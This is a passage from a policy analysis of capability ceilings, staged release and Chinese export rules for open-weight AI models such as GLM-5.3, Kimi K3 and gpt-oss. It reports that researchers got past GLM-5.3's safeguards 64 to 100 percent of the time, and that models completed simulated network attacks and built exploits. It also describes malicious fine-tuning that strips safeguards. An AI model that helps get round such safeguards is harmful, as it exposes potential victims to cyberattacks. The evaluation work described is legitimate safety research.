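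Meta's cyber threshold is now lower and more exact. In 2025 it was a fully automated attack on a corporate network with the best available protection, which *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said seemed very high. The 2026 version refers to networks with protection typical of their kind. Meta first gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If its success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the model Moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it High until it has taken harder tests. The rating is confirmed if the model either completes one attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

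Some Chinese open models may already be close to that line. Kimi K3 has completed AISI's simulated corporate attack, though with no active defenders. GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox, but from existing patches.

Meta has also become more open about how it applies its rules. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing any assessment of them against its own framework. In version 2, Meta promises a report for each major release, and its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the closed Muse Spark. But Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open when it released the model's weights on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers to a model card with detailed results and states that the model met the release thresholds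 of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the third name for Meta's rules in under two years. Meta did not say in the announcement whether the model met those thresholds without its safeguards or only with them.

Meta keeps its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This policy works as a ceiling in practice, but Wang did not tie it to a test result.

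### OpenAI's High level

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI concluded that malicious fine-tuning would not raise the model to the company's High capability threshold and that releasing it would add little to what open models could already do in biology.

OpenAI can release a closed model that it treats as High capability, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. Its framework commits it to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk" from such models. Many of these are possible for a closed service but not for an open model, so the same threshold is a much stricter limit on open weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied this threshold to the most dangerous version of the model it could make, and did not need a separate one.

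OpenAI's process also had more outside scrutiny than most. The evaluation group METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and a third expert, Daniel Kang, reviewed the fine-tuning method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. But OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, rather than the reviewers, judged whether the model had reached High.

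### A Chinese framework for open weights

Shanghai AI Lab, a large Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 in July 2026. It sets red lines (outcomes that nobody should accept) and yellow lines (early warning signs) for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. A model in the green zone needs only standard precautions. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation, and in the red zone the developer restricts deployment or even development. Shanghai AI Lab has tested models against an earlier version, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 difficult scenarios to the hacking tests.

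Framework 2.0 relies heavily on controls that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. In the yellow zone, for example, developers should check who their customers are, filter requests and oversee where the model runs. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore wrote a companion for open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026. It asks developers to consider four dimensions of risk together.

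A hypothetical model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software illustrates these factors. The deployment environment is where people run the model and who oversees them. For published weights, that could be any computer in any country. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself. Enabling capability is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights after fine-tuning, especially in skills whose absence currently limits attackers. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, which here depends partly on how quickly hospitals install patches. An open release can improve resilience because hospital security staff can use the model too.

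The first three dimensions determine how much danger the release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first exceeds the second. The framework sets no numbers, although Chinese regulation uses numerical pass marks elsewhere. Developers make one overall judgment rather than testing each dimension separately, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about the same model.

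Differences in resilience make it especially hard to set a ceiling for open weights, because an open release reaches every country at once. The hospital model might be tolerable in a country that patches its hospitals within days but dangerous in one that takes months. A developer that considered only its home country would set the ceiling too high for many others.

The zones also work differently for open models. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if even uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions pose a broadly acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it can give vetted researchers access or offer the model as a service while it considers whether to publish the weights, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If a published model later turns out to be in the red zone, the developer has to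 rely on hosting sites and defenders to limit the damage.

So the ceiling on publishing weights is the boundary between green and yellow, which a model reaches well before any red line.

### Why open models might need a lower line

Z.ai and Concordia AI argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one. They cite *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) to support a different safety margin for open weights. A closed service can block some attackers, so it can offer a more capable model at the same risk.

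A simple calculation shows how much lower the capability ceiling might be for open release than for a closed service. Let H(c) be the harm that people would cause with a model of capability c if nobody stopped them, and let L be the most harm that society will accept. The ceiling for open release is where H(c) = L. If a closed service prevents a share s of the harm, its ceiling is where (1 − s) × H(c) = L. A service that prevents 90 percent of the harm could therefore offer a model with ten times the potential harm of the most dangerous acceptable open model, or twice the potential harm if it prevents half.

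The argument is therefore only as strong as the protections on closed models, and Z.ai and Concordia AI concede that these have gaps. For example, attackers can override safeguards through some companies' fine-tuning services. The calculation also leaves out how open models help defenders. The two organisations think collective safety work might justify raising the thresholds for open models over time.

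Z.ai and Concordia AI apply the lower line to a model's capability as released, partly because attackers can improve the model later. If testers have already made the model as dangerous as they can, as OpenAI did, their results account for such improvements, and lowering the line for the same reason would count them twice. A somewhat lower line could still make sense, because nobody can monitor or recall the copies, but the reduction should be smaller.

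### Who decides, and what the lines have stopped

No developer appears to have announced that one of these lines stopped an open release.

| Framework | What the developer assesses | What happens at the line | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Help towards listed catastrophes | No release until the risk is Moderate | Senior leaders |
| Meta, 2026 | Much the same, with some example scores | Release only with validated mitigations | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
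| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Capability after malicious fine-tuning | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk | Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence |
| Framework 2.0 | Red and yellow lines in several fields | Authorisation at yellow, restrictions at red | The developer's own committees |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI | Four dimensions judged together | Restricted or staged release at yellow, suspension at red | The developer |

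In every case, the organisation that wants to publish the model also judges whether it may. No release is known to have been blocked, so a government can't point to a case in which one of these ceilings held under commercial pressure. This doesn't prove that the ceilings are too high, since the released models may have been safe enough and developers may have quietly kept others closed.

### Compute, capability and comparison

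Training compute is the easiest measure to set a threshold on because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Meta's framework covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as well as models trained with less compute that are likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous field. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold to decide which models create extra duties for their developers, but neither threshold limits which models can be released.

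Compute would make a poor ceiling. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if the chips had run throughout at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to their peak at a commonly used precision, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of 10²⁶. Yet OpenAI thought there was a plausible chance that fine-tuning could bring the model to High capability. A compute ceiling would also treat a model trained without dangerous biology data the same as one trained on a lot of it, so it would give developers no reason to filter that data out.

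An absolute capability line specifies what a model must not be able to do, and it stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model. One example is Meta's test of whether a model can complete an attack on a corporate network without setting off an alarm. This kind of line gives developers a reason to filter their training data.

An absolute line still needs careful wording, because a phrase like "as good as an expert" is ambiguous. On OpenAI's test of correcting laboratory protocols, the median expert scored 42 percent and the experts' consensus scored 54 percent, so a model that scored 48 percent would beat the median but not the consensus. An absolute line can also become outdated if defences improve. If hospitals learned to patch their software within hours, a model that was too dangerous in 2026 might become fairly harmless.

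A relative line depends on what a release adds to the models people already have, so it tracks marginal risk most closely. OpenAI took this approach when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models. Moonshot's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" is also relative, because that frontier moves whenever anyone builds a better model.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers compare their models with a variety of baselines, including human performance in some cases. A baseline that includes closed models sets a much higher ceiling than one limited to open models. A baseline of open models can be either a single model or a composite of several. The open model closest to gpt-oss varied across biology tests, so OpenAI was in effect comparing gpt-oss with a composite of the best rivals, which is harder to beat than any single model. Using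 a composite is fair if attackers can easily switch between models, but less so if they need one model to do everything.

### How a relative line drifts

Suppose a rule allows each open release to exceed the best existing open model by 5 percent on some measure of dangerous capability. If every developer uses the full allowance, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the permitted level after n releases is the starting level multiplied by 1.05ⁿ. The level rises 63 percent after ten releases and more than doubles after 15, without any developer breaking the rule. With a 10 percent allowance, it would rise 159 percent after ten releases.

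The drift depends on the number of releases, so it speeds up as more companies publish models. Five developers that each publish two a year could use up those ten releases in twelve months.

A 63 percent higher score need not mean 63 percent more harm. An attack may require a long series of steps, and a model that can handle most of them may be of little use until it can handle all of them. The danger could then rise sharply with a release only 5 percent better than the one before.

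A capability ceiling can drift upward even under a rule that allows no increase. If a test can't reliably detect differences smaller than 5 percent, a ban on any "significant advance" in practice permits advances of up to about 5 percent.

A baseline can change while a test is under way, as it did in OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss. The company at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. Their results confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the abilities of open models. Against the original baseline alone, the release might have looked like a modest advance. An article on the website of the Centre for Future Generations criticised this sort of release test as "based on a moving target", tied to internal frameworks and without outside oversight.

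Z.ai and Concordia AI recognise that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable on its own. They ask developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold. But no single developer is responsible for the total, and each can correctly say that its own model added little.

Freezing the baseline would prevent the drift, and Meta has partly done this. Both versions of its framework consider only "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that people couldn't already cause with existing tools. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from those tools. Under the old wording, each new AI model could have counted as an existing tool and made the next one look harmless. But Meta's definition of an uplift trial still lets the comparison group use existing AI models.

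### Holding back what people already have

Supporters of relative lines can reply that a frozen baseline leads to pointless restrictions. If a criminal can already download a model that scores 100, stopping an American company from publishing another that scores 100 protects hardly anyone and gives the market to whoever published first. Meta would face this problem if it held back a model because of hacking skills that Kimi or GLM already had.

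The reply is right about a model that only matches what is already available. It doesn't justify releasing a model that goes 5 percent further, and all the drift in the example came from those 5 percent steps. A government could therefore keep a fixed ceiling and make an exception for models that match but don't exceed one that anyone can already download.

When testers judge whether a new model matches an existing one, they should compare cost and hardware as well as ability, and check whether the existing model is as easy to fine-tune. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers. A criminal who could run a dangerous model at home would no longer need a hosting company, which might notice what he was doing. If the only existing model of equal ability needed a rack of specialised chips, releasing one that could run at home would therefore add real risk.

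One developer outside the rules can weaken this exception by raising the permitted level for everyone. How much that matters depends on how many countries take part. Most of the leading open models come from China and most of the rest from the United States, so what is "already available" in 2028 depends largely on what those two governments allow in 2027. They could change what is released by acting together, whereas a government acting alone has to accept whatever other countries release.

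### A line that two governments could share

China and the United States would probably find it easiest to agree on capability ceilings for biology and hacking. Meta and China's Framework 2.0 both cover these fields. Framework 2.0 also covers large-scale manipulation, but the two governments are unlikely to agree on which political messages count as harmful.

They would then need a common measure that didn't require them to exchange secret test questions, and models that are already public could provide one. The two governments' institutes could each take the same 20 open models, fine-tune them on an agreed budget, score them with their own private tests, and compare only the rankings. If the rankings were close, the governments could name one of the 20 as the ceiling, and developers would not publish a new model that performed better after the same fine-tuning. Both sides could download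 the named model, whose weights would never change, and repeat the measurement whenever they liked.

If the rankings differed, the two sides would learn, before any company's new model was at stake, that their tests measured different things. The same exercise could help them choose a safety margin. They could test how much other people's fine-tuning and tools had improved the older models among the 20 since release, and set the ceiling that far below the level they feared.

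This method can't set a ceiling above the level open models have already reached, and in biology the level that worries governments may still be higher. For biology, governments could instead use the scores of human experts, if both institutes recruited experts with similar training and agreed in advance whether to use the median or the consensus.

The hardest thing to agree on may be what happens when one government wants to change the ceiling and the other doesn't. If the old ceiling stays in force, a promoting government could be stuck with a limit that better defences have made unnecessary. If it lapses, either government can end it by refusing to negotiate. A possible compromise is to raise the ceiling automatically by a small amount each year and make larger changes only by agreement. At 5 percent a year, the ceiling would rise by 63 percent in ten years, however many models companies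 released.

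## What staged release gains

Staged release, the last of the four conditions, gives testers and defenders time to work with a model while the developer can still change or withdraw it. OpenAI set the precedent in 2019. It was worried about misuse, so it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, ending with the largest.

Developers can stage a release by time, giving some people the model before everyone gets the weights, or by user, giving some people access that others never get. Z.ai announced both for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the company would hold back the weights for about two weeks and reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. Releasing the weights would weaken that programme, because it could then restrict only the people who use Z.ai's own service.

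### From internal use to public weights

Thinking Machines and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describe overlapping sets of steps. The table orders them by how much control the developer gives up.

| Who has access | What they can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Anything | Retrain the model or shelve it |
| Vetted testers and defenders | Send requests, sometimes with safeguards off | Watch every request and end access |
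| Customers of a monitored interface | Send requests | Monitor, filter and ban |
| Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service | Train their own version without holding the file | Monitor, refuse and revoke |
| Approved downloaders | Study, change and run the weights | Enforce a contract |
| Everyone | Study, change and run the weights | Post a better version |

The biggest loss of control comes when the first copy of the weights leaves the developer's machines. Transformer suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, but a single leak would make them public.

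Hosted fine-tuning stops just short of releasing the weights. Thinking Machines argues that it offers most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this step. A ministry that wants to run the model offline would still need the weights.

### Fourteen days for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In a post quoted by traeai, the company cited "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The weights came out two weeks after the launch, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights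 Go Public* (2026), citing CAISI's parent agency.

Access was wider during those two weeks than the announcement suggests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* noted on launch day that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the cheapest subscription costs $18 a month, and that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still withholding the full model's weights.

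It is hard to tell what the partners tested. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores for coding and hacking but no results from safety tests. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and it seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what other testers have found with open models.

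There is a little more evidence of repairs. On launch day, Z.ai opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers with a GLM model. But its models had found the listed flaws before the two weeks began, and the total doesn't show how many were fixed by the end.

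The main outside evaluations of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect its release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. In late October the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

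Safety probably explains most of the delay, but not all of it. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, according to Dataconomy, and released the weights on 16 June, according to CAISI. Customers had therefore already received a three-day head start with that model, so safety may account for only the other eleven days or so of this delay. Waiting those extra days put Z.ai at a disadvantage, since Kimi K3 was already available to download. But announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately also advertises its capabilities.

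### Eleven days for Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. There is no public sign that it fixed anything in response to the British and American test between those dates.

Wagner's remark in August implies that Moonshot had not publicly given safety as its reason for the interval. A commercial reason is more likely, because for eleven days anyone who wanted the model had to get it from Moonshot. Sharma writes that the company's revenue from its paid interface has reportedly tripled since K3's release. But most of that period came after the weights were public, so the figure doesn't show how much the eleven days were worth.

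Even if Moonshot meant it as a sales period, the interval gave two governments time to test the model. A government could ask for more such intervals without first convincing companies that their models are dangerous.

### Thinking Machines' stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines gives each stage of release a purpose. Defenders get early access through an interface so that they can find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders then get fine-tuning access to build protective tools. The company cites the winners of a US government competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings. Finally, the public gets monitored access, so the developer can see what kinds of misuse to expect once it removes the controls.

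Before each step, the developer would ask whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A model could become safe to publish without changing, once enough organisations had patched their systems or learned to detect attacks. The company also wants the stages to move quickly, since defenders gain little from studying an outdated model.

Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process, or how to measure readiness. It promises a more detailed framework with stop conditions. A government could fill part of the gap with existing tests. It might allow public access through an interface once testers have scored how dangerous the model is after malicious fine-tuning. It might then allow publication of the weights once that score is below the capability ceiling, or once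 users have installed fixes for the worst flaws the model found.

Thinking Machines has not yet applied staged release to a model that it considers dangerous. It published the weights of its Inkling model at launch and held back those of Inkling-Small until testing was finished, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Four outside organisations tested Inkling in advance. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. Most open developers do less testing than this, but OpenAI went further by also training gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks.

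### How long a delay really lasts

Delaying a release protects people only until someone else publishes weights that are about as dangerous. If D is the planned delay and T is the time until comparable weights appear elsewhere, both counted from the model's launch, the effective delay is the smaller of D and T.

The 2026 releases give two rough values for T. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.3, which equals K3 in general ability and is better at hacking, on 28 August, 43 days after K3's launch. GLM-5.3 went longer without an open rival. CAISI in September and Irregular in October both found it the strongest open model for hacking that they had tested, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared around 4 November, about 82 days after GLM-5.3's launch.

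| Planned delay | Effective delay if T is 43 days | Effective delay if T is 82 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Six months | 43 days | 82 days |

Short delays keep their full value in both cases. Extending a delay from 30 days to six months makes the developer wait six times as long but provides only 1.4 to 2.7 times the protection. During the remaining months, the developer loses users to its rival and attackers use the rival's model.

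Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos models. The argument is good against relying on one company to hold back a capability indefinitely, but much weaker against a month's delay.

The gain from a delay also depends on which skill the government is worried about. On a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai's model card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5 percent and Kimi K3 80 percent. K3 was already public, so delaying GLM-5.3 kept little of this skill from attackers. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and K3 32.2 percent, so the delay did withhold ability that K3 didn't already provide.

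Developers can make T longer by waiting together. If a rival's comparable model is ready r days after the first one and its developer waits d days before publishing the weights, then T = r + d. GLM-5.3 launched 29 days after Kimi K3 and its developer waited another 14 to publish the weights, which gives the 43 days above. If both developers have to wait the same D days, T becomes r + D, which can't be shorter than D, so the whole delay is effective. A six-month delay is mostly wasted when only one company adopts it, but it could work if China and the United States both required it, at least until a developer somewhere else caught up.

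### Whether defenders use the time

The best evidence for what staged release gains comes from a closed model. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model of similar skill. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The defenders had a head start of four to five months, which they used to look for flaws.

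Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and repair vulnerabilities faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the repairs. If so, two more weeks help a company that can update its own servers overnight much more than a hospital with old equipment. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, has traditionally given vendors 90 days before publishing the details. Z.ai and Moonshot each waited less than 18 days.

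A badly timed release could leave some users worse off, because a model can build attacks from patches that users haven't installed, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. If vendors publish hundreds of patches near the end of a delay and the weights come out the next day, attackers get both a list of flaws and a tool for exploiting them. The release date should therefore depend on whether fixes exist and how many machines have installed them.

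Testing a model takes less time than repairing software. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights came out and published its GLM-5.3 assessment after 20. The preliminary test of Kimi K3 took a week. So eleven days is enough for a preliminary test, and a full assessment would fit within the 30-day US review if testers started at once and had the access they needed.

Defences in biology take far longer to build, so a delay of a few weeks would help defenders little. It would still give testers time to find out whether the model is dangerous. If it is, restricting which users get access is the only kind of staging that helps much.

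### Whether a stage can end in refusal

Thinking Machines says its stages are "not a fixed sequence" that automatically ends in publication. The yellow and red zones in Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework also allow for refusing publication.

Z.ai and Moonshot both announced at the start when they would publish the weights. A developer can still miss an announced date, but it then has to explain the delay to customers and investors. Its testers also know that everyone expects the model to pass. A government that wants to be able to refuse a release should have developers announce what the model must achieve and the earliest date on which it could be published.

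A developer refused permission to publish a model's weights could still earn money by offering the model through a monitored interface or hosted fine-tuning, and could apply again when defences had improved. The danger for a promoting government is that a company with a profitable paid service could keep finding safety reasons to put off publication. A time limit on each stage, after which the developer must publish the weights or explain why it won't, would make that harder.

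### Why staging may suit promoting governments

A government that wants open models can accept staged release more easily than a ceiling, because by default it still gets the open model. The developer can sell access before it releases the weights, so even a fairly small company could probably afford to wait a month. Each country can choose its own testers and defenders, and none has to show unpublished weights to a rival.

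The policy is also easy to present as support for openness. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have the defensive tools that closed companies give to a few chosen users. Wagner described this as a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". Beijing could require such a programme without appearing to copy an American restriction.

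Countries without a leading laboratory have more reason to hesitate. The developer chooses its early partners and is unlikely to choose a hospital in Malaysia. The hospital would benefit from patches to widely used software, but might get no help with its own systems before attackers had the model. These governments could ask for early access for their national cybersecurity agencies in return for supporting a common delay.

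### The data that would show whether staging works

More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites a 6 October article for this by Nathan Lambert, the writer of Interconnects, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is reassuring, but it is almost no evidence of whether staging helped. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and even if there were few attacks, the two-week delay may not have been the reason.

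For each serious flaw found during the delay, developers could start by publishing when the vendor learned of it, when a fix came out, and what share of users had installed the fix by the day the weights became public. If few users have installed the fixes by then, the delay isn't protecting many people, however many flaws defenders find.

Investigators would also need to record which model attackers used, if they can tell, and whether early partners had already reported the flaw. Comparing attacks before and after each release would help a little. But there are only a few major releases a year, and other models keep improving, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the delay from everything else.

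A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. If more open-source projects apply for Z.ai's scanning programme than it can handle at once, the company could choose by lottery which to scan before the next weights come out and which to scan afterwards. Researchers would count the serious flaws attackers exploited in each group over the following months. Serious attacks on any one project are rare, so the trial would need hundreds of projects, perhaps pooled across several developers.

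## What China requires of open releases

China is the best available test of whether a promoting government will accept conditions on open releases. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, and the Chinese government can stop them. Since October 2026 it has required developers to register certain transfers of AI technology abroad, which in practice seems to include publishing new weights. Developers have to state what they are exporting, to whom and for how much, but the ministry's list of required information doesn't include how dangerous the model is.

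### Proposals for tiered control

Chinese legal scholars had been proposing stricter rules. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested dividing open-source AI into three tiers at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within a strictly controlled scope.

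Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the state, which may have little to do with how much harm it could cause. Huang Li, whose research has funding from a major state programme, instead proposes a list, based on harm, of models that nobody may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

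Huang's proposal is the closest of the Chinese proposals to a capability ceiling, but it sets no specific level of capability. Many models can find some software flaws, so the second half of her list, read literally, would bar most capable open models, including ones no more capable than those people can already download.

Some foreign analysts also expected Beijing to become stricter. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might decide open models were too dangerous to release as their cyber and biological risks approached those of Claude Mythos.

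By then the Commerce Ministry had already consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their weights and transfers of key training data, according to a report summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Overseas customers would still have been able to use the models as a service. The stated aim was to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and its star start-ups. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at these meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

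A limit on foreign downloads would have ended open release as Chinese companies practise it. Three months later, the ministry proposed something much milder.

### A duty in force and a draft for comment

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which has two parts with different legal force. News coverage often treated it as a single set of new export rules.

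One part of the requirements is a draft in which the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's existing catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. They invited comments until 15 November. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue has two sections. Nobody may export technologies in the prohibited section under any circumstances. Exports of restricted technologies are subject to review under procedures set out in other laws.

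The AI additions would become final around the end of April 2027 if they take as long as the previous revision. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, the ministry put the earlier draft out for comment on 2 January 2025. The revised catalogue appeared on 15 July, 194 days later.

The other part took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters have to register on a ministry website before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports begun but not finished by 16 October. The duty applies to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases in which a foreign party gains ownership or control of Chinese technology. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

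The registration form covers the registrant, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the estimated price. It suits a sale better than an open release, because a file anyone can download has no single recipient, destination or price. A ministry spokesperson, quoted by CCTV News (2026), said the register would show officials what companies want to export and help guard against potential risks.

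### Which models the draft would restrict

The annex to the announcement contains the thresholds. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *No Escape Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, reports that the draft restricts a large model that meets any one of three criteria:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten models in the world.

The draft restricts models trained on "important data", regardless of size. It prohibits exports of models trained on "core data", a legal category for data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests.

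Three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten.

The first two criteria can produce different results for similar models. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text, multiplied by the number of fragments. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each fragment, and trains on 30 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the draft would still restrict the model because of its size. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them for each fragment would cross the compute threshold after about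 33 trillion fragments.

Neither number measures danger, so filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would not lift the restriction.

The top-ten criterion at least concerns what a model can do, but it covers ten models however dangerous or harmless they are, and a model can drop off the list because competitors have overtaken it. Someone also has to choose the ranking, and a developer can't be sure where its model will place before training ends.

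The draft has separate thresholds for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. One covers agents that can divide a job into a chain of at least 20 sub-tasks with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of the sub-tasks. If each sub-task succeeds independently 90 percent of the time, such an agent finishes all 20 in only about 12 percent of attempts (0.9²⁰). Another threshold covers agents that can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools. Both abilities are at least as typical of useful office software as of a weapon.

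### How the draft treats published weights

Reports of the announcement conflicted on what it meant for open models. Rong's headline called it a ban, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentioned simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry's statements, spread over two documents, largely resolve the conflict.

The announcement excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion applies to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights were public before October, but not to models that haven't been published yet.

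For new releases, the ministry's spokesperson said in a Q&A issued the same day that open-sourcing AI technology will qualify for automatic licensing and similar measures (Xinhua, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue*, 2026). The ministry sums this up in a four-character phrase that means roughly "report it and export it". Publishing the weights of a restricted model would therefore count as an export, but with much easier approval than usual. The spokesperson qualified the phrase with a word meaning "basically", which leaves officials some room to slow a release.

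The same interview explains how the draft would treat other ways of supplying a restricted model to foreign users.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New weights published openly | Export, with automatic licensing |
| An API, website, app or hosted software | Outside the controls on model exports |
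| A light version on users' own devices | Outside the controls on model exports |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |

Automatic licensing can only help with technologies in the restricted section, since nobody can license a prohibited export. A model trained on core data could presumably not be published at all. This would block some open releases, but it would protect the state's secrets, because people can sometimes extract training data from published weights.

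### The cyber provisions

The draft list prohibits exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exports of technology that uses AI to discover vulnerabilities. The spokesperson warned that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it.

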